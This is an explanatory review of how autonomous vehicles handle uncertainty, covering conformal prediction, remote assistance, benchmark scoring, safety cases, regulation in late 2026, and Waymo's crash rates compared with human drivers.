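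For a target of 90 percent coverage, the method takes the 136th of 150 scores. The table shows how much caution each target required. "Pessimistic prediction" means averaging the worst 10 percent of the futures the software sampled, instead of using a single expected future.

| Target coverage | Prediction | Margin | Coverage reached | Paths certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Single | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
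| 90% | Pessimistic | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| 95% | Single | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| 95% | Pessimistic | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

The pessimistic prediction already allowed for most bad outcomes, so conformal prediction had little to correct. This is a good reason to combine the two methods. With only the single prediction, a developer would have had to withhold certificates from almost 60 percent of paths to meet the stricter target.

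Even the best version left about one path in eight uncertified, and the car still has to act in those cases. In up to three of the 150 test drives, depending on the method, the software certified a path that would have overlapped another road user. The guarantee allows such misses, and with 150 calibration drives the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below one in 151.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a car that acts on its certificates. In a closed-loop test of 50 scenarios, Chang and Ahmed used a simplified check, without the conformal margin, and replaced paths with negative predicted clearance. They found no clear improvement in clearance or collisions.

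### A monitor that judges paths from images

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict collisions without tracking objects. They drew a car's planned path on its camera image and asked a vision-language model whether the path was safe. Of 15,321 images from the CARLA simulator, 2,489 showed a path that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds. Two general-purpose models, Qwen and Cosmos, flagged only 4.6 and 39.1 percent of these dangerous paths.

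The researchers then added a small classifier that used the model's internal signals. They calibrated its threshold separately for safe and dangerous paths, because dangerous paths are rarer and a single threshold would mostly reflect the safe ones. They also gave more weight to calibration images resembling the current scene, then corrected the result with images they had held back. With a target of 90 percent, the monitor flagged 89.6 percent of dangerous paths with Qwen and 88.4 percent with Cosmos. Without the weighting by scene, these figures fell to 77.5 and 80.5 percent.

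The monitor also raised many false alarms, flagging 52 percent of safe paths with Qwen and 45 percent with Cosmos. Dangerous paths are far rarer on real roads than in this test, so nearly every alarm there would be false. If one path in 10,000 led to a collision, a car using the Qwen version would raise about 5,000 false alarms for each real danger. That is too many for the car to respond with emergency braking, but a monitor like this could still select recordings for engineers to examine.

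Kumar and colleagues got a better trade-off from a small network that sets a different margin for each case. On three sets of images, two of them from driving, it made the margins around detected objects 46 to 54 percent narrower while keeping coverage at about 90 percent. In simulated robot navigation, it raised the success rate from 87.8 to 91.5 percent compared with a fixed margin and cut the extra distance travelled from 12.2 to 4.5 percent. The robot kept further from obstacles in doorways and at corners and closer to them in wide passages. The tests simulated indoor robots, so they don't show how well a car would do among moving traffic.

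### When new drives differ from the old ones

All these guarantees assume that the new drive and the calibration drives are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. This assumption fails if engineers calibrate in summer and the car then drives in snow. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists weather, lighting and changes of sensor as likely problems. The system that produces the scores also has to stay the same, so developers must recalculate the scores when they update the driving software. They can do this by running the new software on old recordings, with the usual limits of an open-loop test.

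This assumption is least reliable for rare events. Suppose a certain kind of roadworks appears on one drive in 10,000. A set of 999 calibration drives will probably contain none, so if the car then meets such roadworks, its past errors don't show how wide the margin should be. The 99 percent guarantee can still be true, because these drives are too rare to affect it.

Long and colleagues tested methods that add an allowance for change. On the turning vehicles, these restored coverage to between 90.5 and 96.9 percent, with a radius of 30 to 37 metres instead of 20. But engineers must decide in advance how large a change to allow for, and the researchers don't yet have a way to estimate it from data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the system measures a condition such as traffic density, generates synthetic data to match, and calculates its margins from that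 data. This worked in a crowd simulator, but engineers must first identify the condition, and the system must be able to measure it.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin as the car drives. After each prediction, the system checks whether the margin was wide enough, and updates the miss rate it aims for:

new rate = old rate + η × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5 percent and η = 0.02, a miss lowers the rate by 0.019, which widens the margin. Each success raises it by 0.001, which narrows the margin a little. It takes 19 successes to cancel one miss, so in the long run about one prediction in 20 misses, whatever the weather does.

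*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this method by steering a simulated robot and a simulated quadrotor around an obstacle while random disturbances push them off course. In 100 runs per condition, the adaptive versions never hit the obstacle. A standard controller that ignored the disturbances never got the robot through safely, and succeeded with the quadrotor in 40 to 45 percent of runs. The paper's version passed closer to the obstacle than a simpler adaptive one, so it was less cautious but no less safe in these tests.

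The method is less reassuring when a car drives into sudden fog, because the guarantee covers only the long-run average. The misses can all come in the first few seconds, and the system widens its margin only after a miss. The method therefore suits frequent small errors, such as misjudging how hard other drivers brake in rain, but can't prepare a car for a hazard where the first miss is a crash.

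*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its planner tests whether recent errors still resemble the calibration errors, and switches to the adaptive method when they don't. This keeps the planner from relying on an outdated guarantee, but the test needs some recent errors before it can detect a change.

### Slowing down and widening margins

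The mildest response to uncertainty is to slow down. Under firm braking, a car stops in less than 6 metres from 30 kilometres an hour, compared with 16 metres from 50. Slowing down also gives the car more time to detect whether a pedestrian is stepping out. As with sudden braking, the risk is a collision with traffic behind, especially on a fast road.

Widening the margin works well when there is space. On a narrow street, giving a cyclist another metre may put the car closer to oncoming traffic. A planner therefore has to compare uncertainties about several road users at once. *UnsDrive* (2026) describes a model that accounts for uncertainty when choosing among possible paths. Its collision rate in open-loop tests was nearly 75 percent lower than the baseline's, but the full model also included two changes to training, so not all of the reduction can be attributed to the uncertainty estimates.

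A car can also hand control to a simpler, more cautious planner when the driving model's uncertainty passes a threshold. A rule-based override, by contrast, acts only when a path breaks a rule. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this uncertainty-based option but warns that uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated when conditions change, which is when they matter most.

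### Asking a person

A driverless car can also send a question to a person in a remote office, who advises the car but does not drive it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the industry standard, which defines remote assistance as information or advice from a remote human when the system "encounters a situation it cannot manage".

The remote agent a car asks for help can be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in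 Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

Stopping and asking were both right, but the car then acted on a wrong answer. A calibrated estimate could have helped here. Suppose the car's own system had put the chance that the bus was loading at 90 percent, and that remote agents answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the odds that the bus was loading would be

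9 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.18 to 1,

or about 15 percent. That is far too high to drive on, so the car should have waited or asked again. The NTSB's account doesn't give the car's own estimate.

There can also be too few helpers to answer the cars' requests. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat unlit signals as four-way stops but sometimes request a "confirmation check". They crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

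A company that sized its team of remote operators for an ordinary day would have too few in an emergency, because many cars become uncertain for the same reason at the same time. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) mentions a team of 70 operators on duty at any moment. If each needed 30 seconds per question, the team could answer 140 questions a minute. If 1,000 cars each sent a question every five minutes, 200 questions would arrive every minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars would be waiting.

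### Stopping

Stopping is the last resort, and its safety depends on where the car stops and for how long, because a stopped car may protect its passengers but block an ambulance. *When Stopping Fails* reports that in many incidents involving failed autonomous vehicles, first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand.

Stopped cars can also block one another, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted some robotaxis did during the blackout. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park before returning them to depots in groups. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should now require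 proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. That demand is reasonable because an earthquake could cut power, damage roads and disrupt the connection to remote helpers at once.

The blackout and the Austin case are good evidence that deployed cars can recognise some situations in which they need help, but weaker evidence that the cars use calibrated estimates of uncertainty. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment, and a fixed rule to ask for confirmation at certain unlit signals could produce the same requests as a measured probability. After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross such junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the backlog, but Waymo's account has no figures for how often its cars ask unnecessarily or fail to ask when they should.

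## Tests and safety arguments before deployment

A company has to decide whether a car is safe enough to send out with nobody inside before it has any driverless miles from that car to judge by. Many safety engineers, including Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, think the decision should rest on an explicit argument and the evidence for it, whatever the car's architecture. On this view, a validation layer doesn't count toward the safety argument until tests show that it stops dangerous paths. A large network that nobody can interpret may still be acceptable if its developer can support the safety claims in other ways.

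The cheapest evidence comes from research benchmarks, which give every driving model the same tasks and score them with the same formula.

### The blind model that did well on nuScenes

Researchers used to compare end-to-end planners mainly on nuScenes, the recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, by measuring how far each planned path lay from the human driver's. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that this test was discredited when a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best planners. Like the networks with the copycat problem, it could stay close to the human path by extending the current motion, but it would have driven into a stopped lorry because it had no information about the road or traffic.

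NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, replaced the distance measure with checks for collisions and for leaving the road. In results that Sural and Rajkumar collected, a blind model of this kind scored 65.6 out of 100 on NAVSIM, while UniAD, which uses cameras, scored 83.4. Holding the current speed and direction scored 20.6. So blindness does lower the score on the newer test, but a model that can't detect anything still gets almost four-fifths of UniAD's points.

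### What the scores reward

In NAVSIM's first version, the planner produces one four-second plan for each recorded scene. The score is

N × D × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12.

N normally falls from 1 to 0 if the plan causes a collision, and D does the same if the car leaves the drivable area. T rewards keeping a safe time gap from a possible collision, P rewards progress and C rewards comfort. A plan to stay parked would earn 7/12, or 58 points out of 100, if it lost points only for progress. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the test as open-loop, despite its simulated scoring, because the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

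NAVSIM's second version tests whether a planner can cope with the results of its own plan. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the two stages. The model makes a first plan, then software works out where that plan would leave the car and generates artificial images from several positions around that point, and the model plans again from those images. The scoring also adds checks on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It doesn't penalise a plan for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene. That is sensible when the driver crossed a line to pass a double-parked van, but it also means that a network may not be penalised for bad habits it has copied from human drivers.

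Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop. For each of its 220 routes, the score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian gets 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway. A car that finishes but runs two red lights gets 49. These weights are good enough for ranking research models, but they are no basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable on a street.

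The table gives some of the best results that Wang and colleagues had compiled by May 2026, with UniAD for comparison.

| System | NAVSIM, original score | NAVSIM, extended score | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive routes with no infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (2023) | 83.4 | Not reported | 45.8 | 16% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 87.5 | 66.8 | 42% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 87.1 | 83.0 | 60% |
| DiffRefiner | Not reported | 87.4 | 87.1 | 71% |
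| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 70% |

The original NAVSIM score now does little to distinguish between good systems. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that its model, DrivoR, comes close to human performance on it. On Bench2Drive, even the best of these systems fails more than a quarter of the routes.

A high average can also hide serious failures. DiffusionDrive averaged 88.1 on NAVSIM even though hundreds of its plans scored zero. The usual scores also don't measure whether a planner obeys the law. When Smirnova and colleagues tested ordinary planners on traffic signs, the planner with the highest conventional driving score, CaRL, had the lowest pass rate for obeying the sign and reaching the destination.

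### How well one test predicts another

Wang and colleagues compared published results to see whether simpler tests predict closed-loop driving performance. Across seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the old distance measure and the Bench2Drive score, but the figures in their table give −0.14. A correlation of −1 would mean that systems with smaller errors always scored higher. With so few systems, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero.

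NAVSIM did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Of its components, progress was the best predictor, at 0.83, while avoiding collisions reached only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, too narrow a range for the low correlation to show that collisions matter less. The 0.90 may partly reflect the systems' ages, since newer systems tend to be better at everything.

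The clearest mismatch is SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight but only the fifth-best Bench2Drive score. Wang and colleagues think its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. This is plausible, but they say the version of the Bench2Drive score they used counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so something else may have gone wrong on those routes.

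A larger problem with all such comparisons is that agreement between a simulation that needs little computation and one that needs a lot can't show that either predicts what happens on a real road. Bench2Drive is a simulator, and *NAVSIM* (2024) and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) checked the first and second versions of NAVSIM against closed-loop scores from another simulator, nuPlan. Both versions agreed with nuPlan fairly well.

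### What a simulated crash rate leaves out

Developers' own simulators are far more elaborate than these benchmarks. Even a perfect one, though, gives only the chance of a crash once a situation has arisen. To get a crash rate, a developer also has to know how often each situation arises:

crashes per mile = the sum, over all situations, of (frequency per mile × chance of a crash).

Suppose a car crashes in 5 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins, or one in 2,000. If real drivers cut in like that once every 50,000 miles, the car will have one such crash every 100 million miles, but if they do it once every 5,000 miles, it will have one every 10 million. The frequency of cut-ins has to be measured on real roads, however many are simulated. A total crash rate calculated this way also omits situations nobody has thought of.

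Newer research simulators such as AlpaSim use neural rendering to produce realistic camera images. These images help test whether a network detects a cyclist, but they don't make the cyclist's behaviour more realistic.

### When the driver, simulator and critic share a model

A blind spot shared by Waymo's driving model, simulator and Critic could leave many more faults undetected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the driving model has 1,000 faults, the simulator stages situations that expose 90 percent of them, and the Critic flags 90 percent of the faults it is shown. If the simulator and Critic miss faults independently, testing finds 810 and leaves 190, many of which further runs will probably find. Now suppose that a gap in the shared model hides 200 of the faults from both the simulator and the Critic. Testing then finds 648 of the other 800 and leaves 352, including the 200 hidden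 faults, which no number of further runs will find.

Waymo reasonably replies that it doesn't rely on the loop alone. It also uses the Critic to examine millions of miles of driving in real traffic each week. Before deploying new software, the company combines several evaluation methods with expert human judgement. It concedes that simulation and supervised driving may "unconsciously smooth over" novel situations, and says that nothing can replace driverless miles.

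Real driving should expose some of the shared blind spots, but only after the cars are on the road, which is too late to inform the decision to deploy them. The Critic may also fail to detect the same faults in real recordings that it fails to detect in simulated ones, unless a passenger complains or there is a collision.

A company could provide better evidence by publishing a forecast before it enters a new city. It could use its simulator to predict how often its cars will brake hard, come too close to a cyclist or request help, and later compare those predictions with what happened. Waymo says it can "precisely measure" the quality of its driving in any scenario, but neither that account nor the earlier one of its shared model gives a figure for how well simulated results have matched real ones. Publishing such figures, if it has them, would strengthen Waymo's case more than another billion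 simulated miles would.

### A safety case for roadworks

*The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. Engineers split each claim into smaller ones until test results or analysis can support each directly. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a proposal for Britain's transport department, would also require an explanation of why the evidence as a whole is complete enough, so successful tests alone would not be sufficient.

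Take the claim that a robotaxi can drive through construction zones in its operating domain without unreasonable risk. One branch of an invented safety case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the zone in time to stop | Miss rates on recorded zones kept out of training, by weather and time of day | All the recordings come from two cities |
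| It stays out of closed lanes and away from workers | Closed-loop simulation, and track tests with cones and dummies | Simulated workers never step outside the cones |
| If it misses the zone, a backup stops it | Tests in which engineers hide the zone from the main system | Low sun blinds the backup too |
| The tests resemble the zones it will meet | A survey of roadworks in the service area | Crews start using a new layout |
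| The company will find out if any of this changes | Monitoring, with a limit at which it pauses service | Nobody records the near misses |

The last column is where a good reviewer would spend most of the time.

Putting numbers on the claim makes it testable. Suppose the fleet passes 500 zones a day, the main system misses one in 1,000, and the backup catches 95 percent of those misses. A car will then enter a closed lane once in 20,000 zones, or about every 40 days. Someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and the safety case should state the limit.

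To show with 95 percent confidence that something happens less than once in n trials, engineers need about 3n independent trials in which it never happens. They would need about 3,000 zones without a miss to show that the main system misses the cones in fewer than one zone in 1,000, and about 60 misses, all caught, to show that the backup catches more than 95 percent of them. At one miss per 1,000 zones, collecting 60 real misses would take about 60,000 zones, so they would create the misses themselves. In a hybrid system, they can delete the cones from the main system's list of objects and see whether the backup still stops the car.

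A pure end-to-end system has no such backup, so its developer would have to show directly that the network enters a closed lane less than once in 20,000 zones, which takes about 60,000 successful trials. The same form of argument applies to both architectures, but a system with a backup can need less evidence. This holds only if the artificial misses resemble real ones and the backup doesn't fail for the same reasons as the main system, and evidence for that kind of independence is limited.

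A safety case that was valid at launch may also not stay valid, because self-driving cars work in complex, unpredictable surroundings, according to Wagner and Carlan, two safety-case specialists. Monitoring can catch some of this before anyone is hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on warning signs in recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good result for such a simple measure, but it won't detect a car that follows the wrong line of cones while keeping a normal distance from the vehicle ahead.

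The company also usually writes its own safety case, and can convince itself that a weak argument is sound. An independent reviewer can partly address this problem, but only with access to the evidence and the authority to reject the safety case.

### Standards for software that isn't broken

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a programming error. But a driving network can run exactly as designed and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which arise from the limits of the function itself. Developers who follow it must look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, and keep reducing the set of hazardous situations they don't yet know about. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

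*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes both standards as insufficient for systems at Level 3 and above, partly because learned components behave probabilistically. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, addresses this by requiring a safety case for the whole system, including the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes. Developers choose their own methods but have to justify them. For a learned component, they have to defend their choice of training data and the way they tested the network, as well as the test score.

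ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data are suitable for those requirements, limit the harm when the component errs, and keep checking it after release. They use this work to support an assurance argument, much as they would under UL 4600.

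None of these standards sets a maximum crash rate or prescribes an architecture. A company can follow them and still have an unsafe car if its safety argument is wrong and nobody notices. The newer ISO guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and 4 systems exempts any system already in operation or under development when it was published, according to the scope in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*. That would exempt most robotaxis now on the road.

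### What regulators require in late 2026

The UN forum on vehicle standards adopted its rules in two versions because its members belong to two different treaties. As of early December 2026, neither version had by itself changed a manufacturer's duties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals. It takes effect six months after the 30 July notice (United Nations, 2026) unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, works through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin adopting it but can decline in writing.

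Both depend more on audited safety management, the safety case and monitoring after deployment than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative told the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley also contrasts this approach with explicit performance metrics in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers that rely on simulation must show that their virtual tools are credible, UN News reports. The European Union's approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, also set criteria for judging virtual test results.

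Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it determines what a competent and careful human driver would do, with no single method presumed better. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it also means two companies can claim to meet the same standard using measurements that aren't comparable.

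Much depends on the people who judge a safety argument, and they may not be ready to do so. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop AI for vehicles. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them.

The United States has no federal approval step before a self-driving car goes on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards, which cover things like brakes and crash protection but not how well it makes driving decisions. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, including cars with automated driving systems. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones,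 and is taking comments until the end of July 2027. Federal rules do require certain crashes to be reported, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew that requirement with less paperwork.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The permits depend on who is in the car and where it will drive, not on how its software chooses a path.

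Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires approved vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. During the consultations that led to the Act, the law commissions also considered requiring them to be as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver. Their report records the view that all three standards were too low. The government scheduled the full approval scheme for the second half of 2027. Until then, driverless services can use a separate permit scheme, which Wayve has so far not used.

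China is going further towards fixed tests. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China endorsed the UN rules and has drafted a mandatory national standard with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. The draft was complete and awaiting approval in June, according to Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). Its standard test scenarios make companies easier to compare, but developers can train for a test they know in advance.

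### Whether end-to-end systems need their own rules

None of these frameworks sets separate requirements for end-to-end systems. Siddartha Khastgir, head of safe autonomy research at Warwick Manufacturing Group, described the UN rules as "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The UN rules don't cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They therefore don't apply to end-to-end systems that a human supervises, such as the one Tesla sells to drivers.

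Japan has asked whether technology-neutral rules are enough. In October 2026 it proposed that the UN working group identify the problems particular to end-to-end driving, discuss possible requirements for it and amend the rules if necessary. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to see how a network reached a decision, reproduce a failure or find the cause of a crash. The subject is on the agenda for the group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Final drafts of any amendments are due by January 2029. Under the group's mandate they must be technology-neutral, so Japan may have to turn its concerns into requirements for everyone, such as being able to reproduce a failure.

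Software updates could cause developers of end-to-end systems more trouble than any rule written specifically for those systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises the UN forum's 2024 recommendation that updates to AI functions should not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. A developer who retrains an end-to-end network to handle roadworks better also changes the software that responds to cyclists, and may need to repeat tests unrelated to roadworks.

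The Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, instead of approving each updated model again. Companies could then repair faults quickly, which would improve safety if the repairs work. But a company with excellent procedures can still release a network that is worse than the one it replaces, so the audit would have to check that testing has caught bad updates before they reached the road.

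## Crash records on public roads

Once a company's driverless cars are on the road, their crashes can confirm or contradict its safety argument. Waymo has by far the longest record. According to Waymo's safety data page, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Companies must report their robotaxis' crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so most of the uncertainty is in the estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had.

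### A fair human benchmark

Automated vehicles and human drivers can be compared by their crashes per mile, but the two groups' crashes are recorded differently. Since 2021, an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, including very minor ones. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of the crashes Waymo has reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. People often don't report such minor crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never learn of 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone.

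Waymo therefore compares outcomes that are likely to be recorded for both its cars and human drivers, such as injuries and airbag deployments. It also corrects for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to police by, in effect, dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68. This raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The correction relies on a national estimate of unreported crashes, which may be wrong for a particular city.

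A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers also has to cover similar roads. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown, the matching human rate is 4.8. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting human crash rates by where its own cars drive, and includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so the benchmark will be inaccurate if Waymo's hours differ much from theirs.

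Finally, researchers have to count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash every 540,000 miles, but the average vehicle was in a crash every 300,000 miles. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, so the fair comparison is with the 300,000-mile figure. Using the 540,000-mile figure would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

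### Waymo's results

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The rates imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with roughly 1,024 for human drivers. The count would vary by chance even if the cars and streets stayed the same. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 157 to 212, which puts the reduction between 79 and 85 percent, so chance clearly does not explain it.

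Serious crashes are far fewer, about 3 against an expected 58, so the interval around the 95 percent reduction is wider, from 85 to 99 percent. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were also serious, the reduction would fall to 90 percent.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had an estimated 404. Its cars also had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The advantage is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 of these, compared with an estimated 169 for human drivers.

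The comparison also varies by city, mostly because human crash rates do. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 71 percent in Phoenix and 90 percent in San Francisco. If the adjustment for dense streets favors Waymo too much, the error would matter most in San Francisco.

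### Checks by insurers and other researchers

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. They reported an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes relative to a benchmark over 7.1 million miles, and a later paper covered 56.7 million miles. Peer review is a useful check on the method, but Waymo chose the benchmark and classified the crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS took all the crashes that companies reported from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard.

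Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these. Collision Repair Mag gives the numbers behind the comparison:

64 crashes / 50 million miles ≈ 1.3 per million,

900,509 crashes / 222 billion miles ≈ 4.1 per million.

That is a 68 percent reduction, or between about 60 and 76 percent allowing for chance in Waymo's count. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's figure. This is the best independent support for Waymo's claim, although IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage.

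The two analyses agree less well on San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes. They measured different things, since IIHS included crashes without injuries and Waymo weighted the human rate towards the streets its cars use. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to police may also have distorted the result. If San Francisco drivers rarely report minor crashes, the human rate there looks too low and Waymo's advantage too small. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human one, but over only 555,000 miles. At the average human rate, a fleet would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result by nearly half.

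Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises two studies that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. These were claims by other people against the vehicle's owner, so they reflect responsibility better than a count of every crash. The studies aren't fully independent, because Waymo helped produce them.

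*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort companies' written crash reports into the categories NHTSA uses for human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a share of driverless crashes less than half as large as their share of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the driverless share was at most 56 percent of the human share. These results fit Waymo's own breakdown, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes are among those with the biggest reductions.

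In the more severe front-to-rear collisions in Jang's study, driverless cars hit someone from behind about once for every eight times someone hit them. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars could have caused some of the collisions in which they were hit, and those collisions would make the cars look better on this measure. Jang didn't find that the driverless cars were stationary unusually often when these collisions happened. This is some evidence against that explanation, though a car can be hit while braking sharply, before it has stopped.

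### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis often drive with nobody aboard who could be injured. In Jang's data, the driverless car had no passengers in 52 percent of crashes. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 14 percent of driverless crashes without passengers, 44 percent of driverless crashes with passengers, and 66 percent of crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in injury share between driverless and human-driven cars.

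Some of the reduction in injuries probably comes from empty seats, since Waymo's cars often have fewer people in them to injure. Waymo says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. Empty seats can't explain why airbags deploy so much less often.

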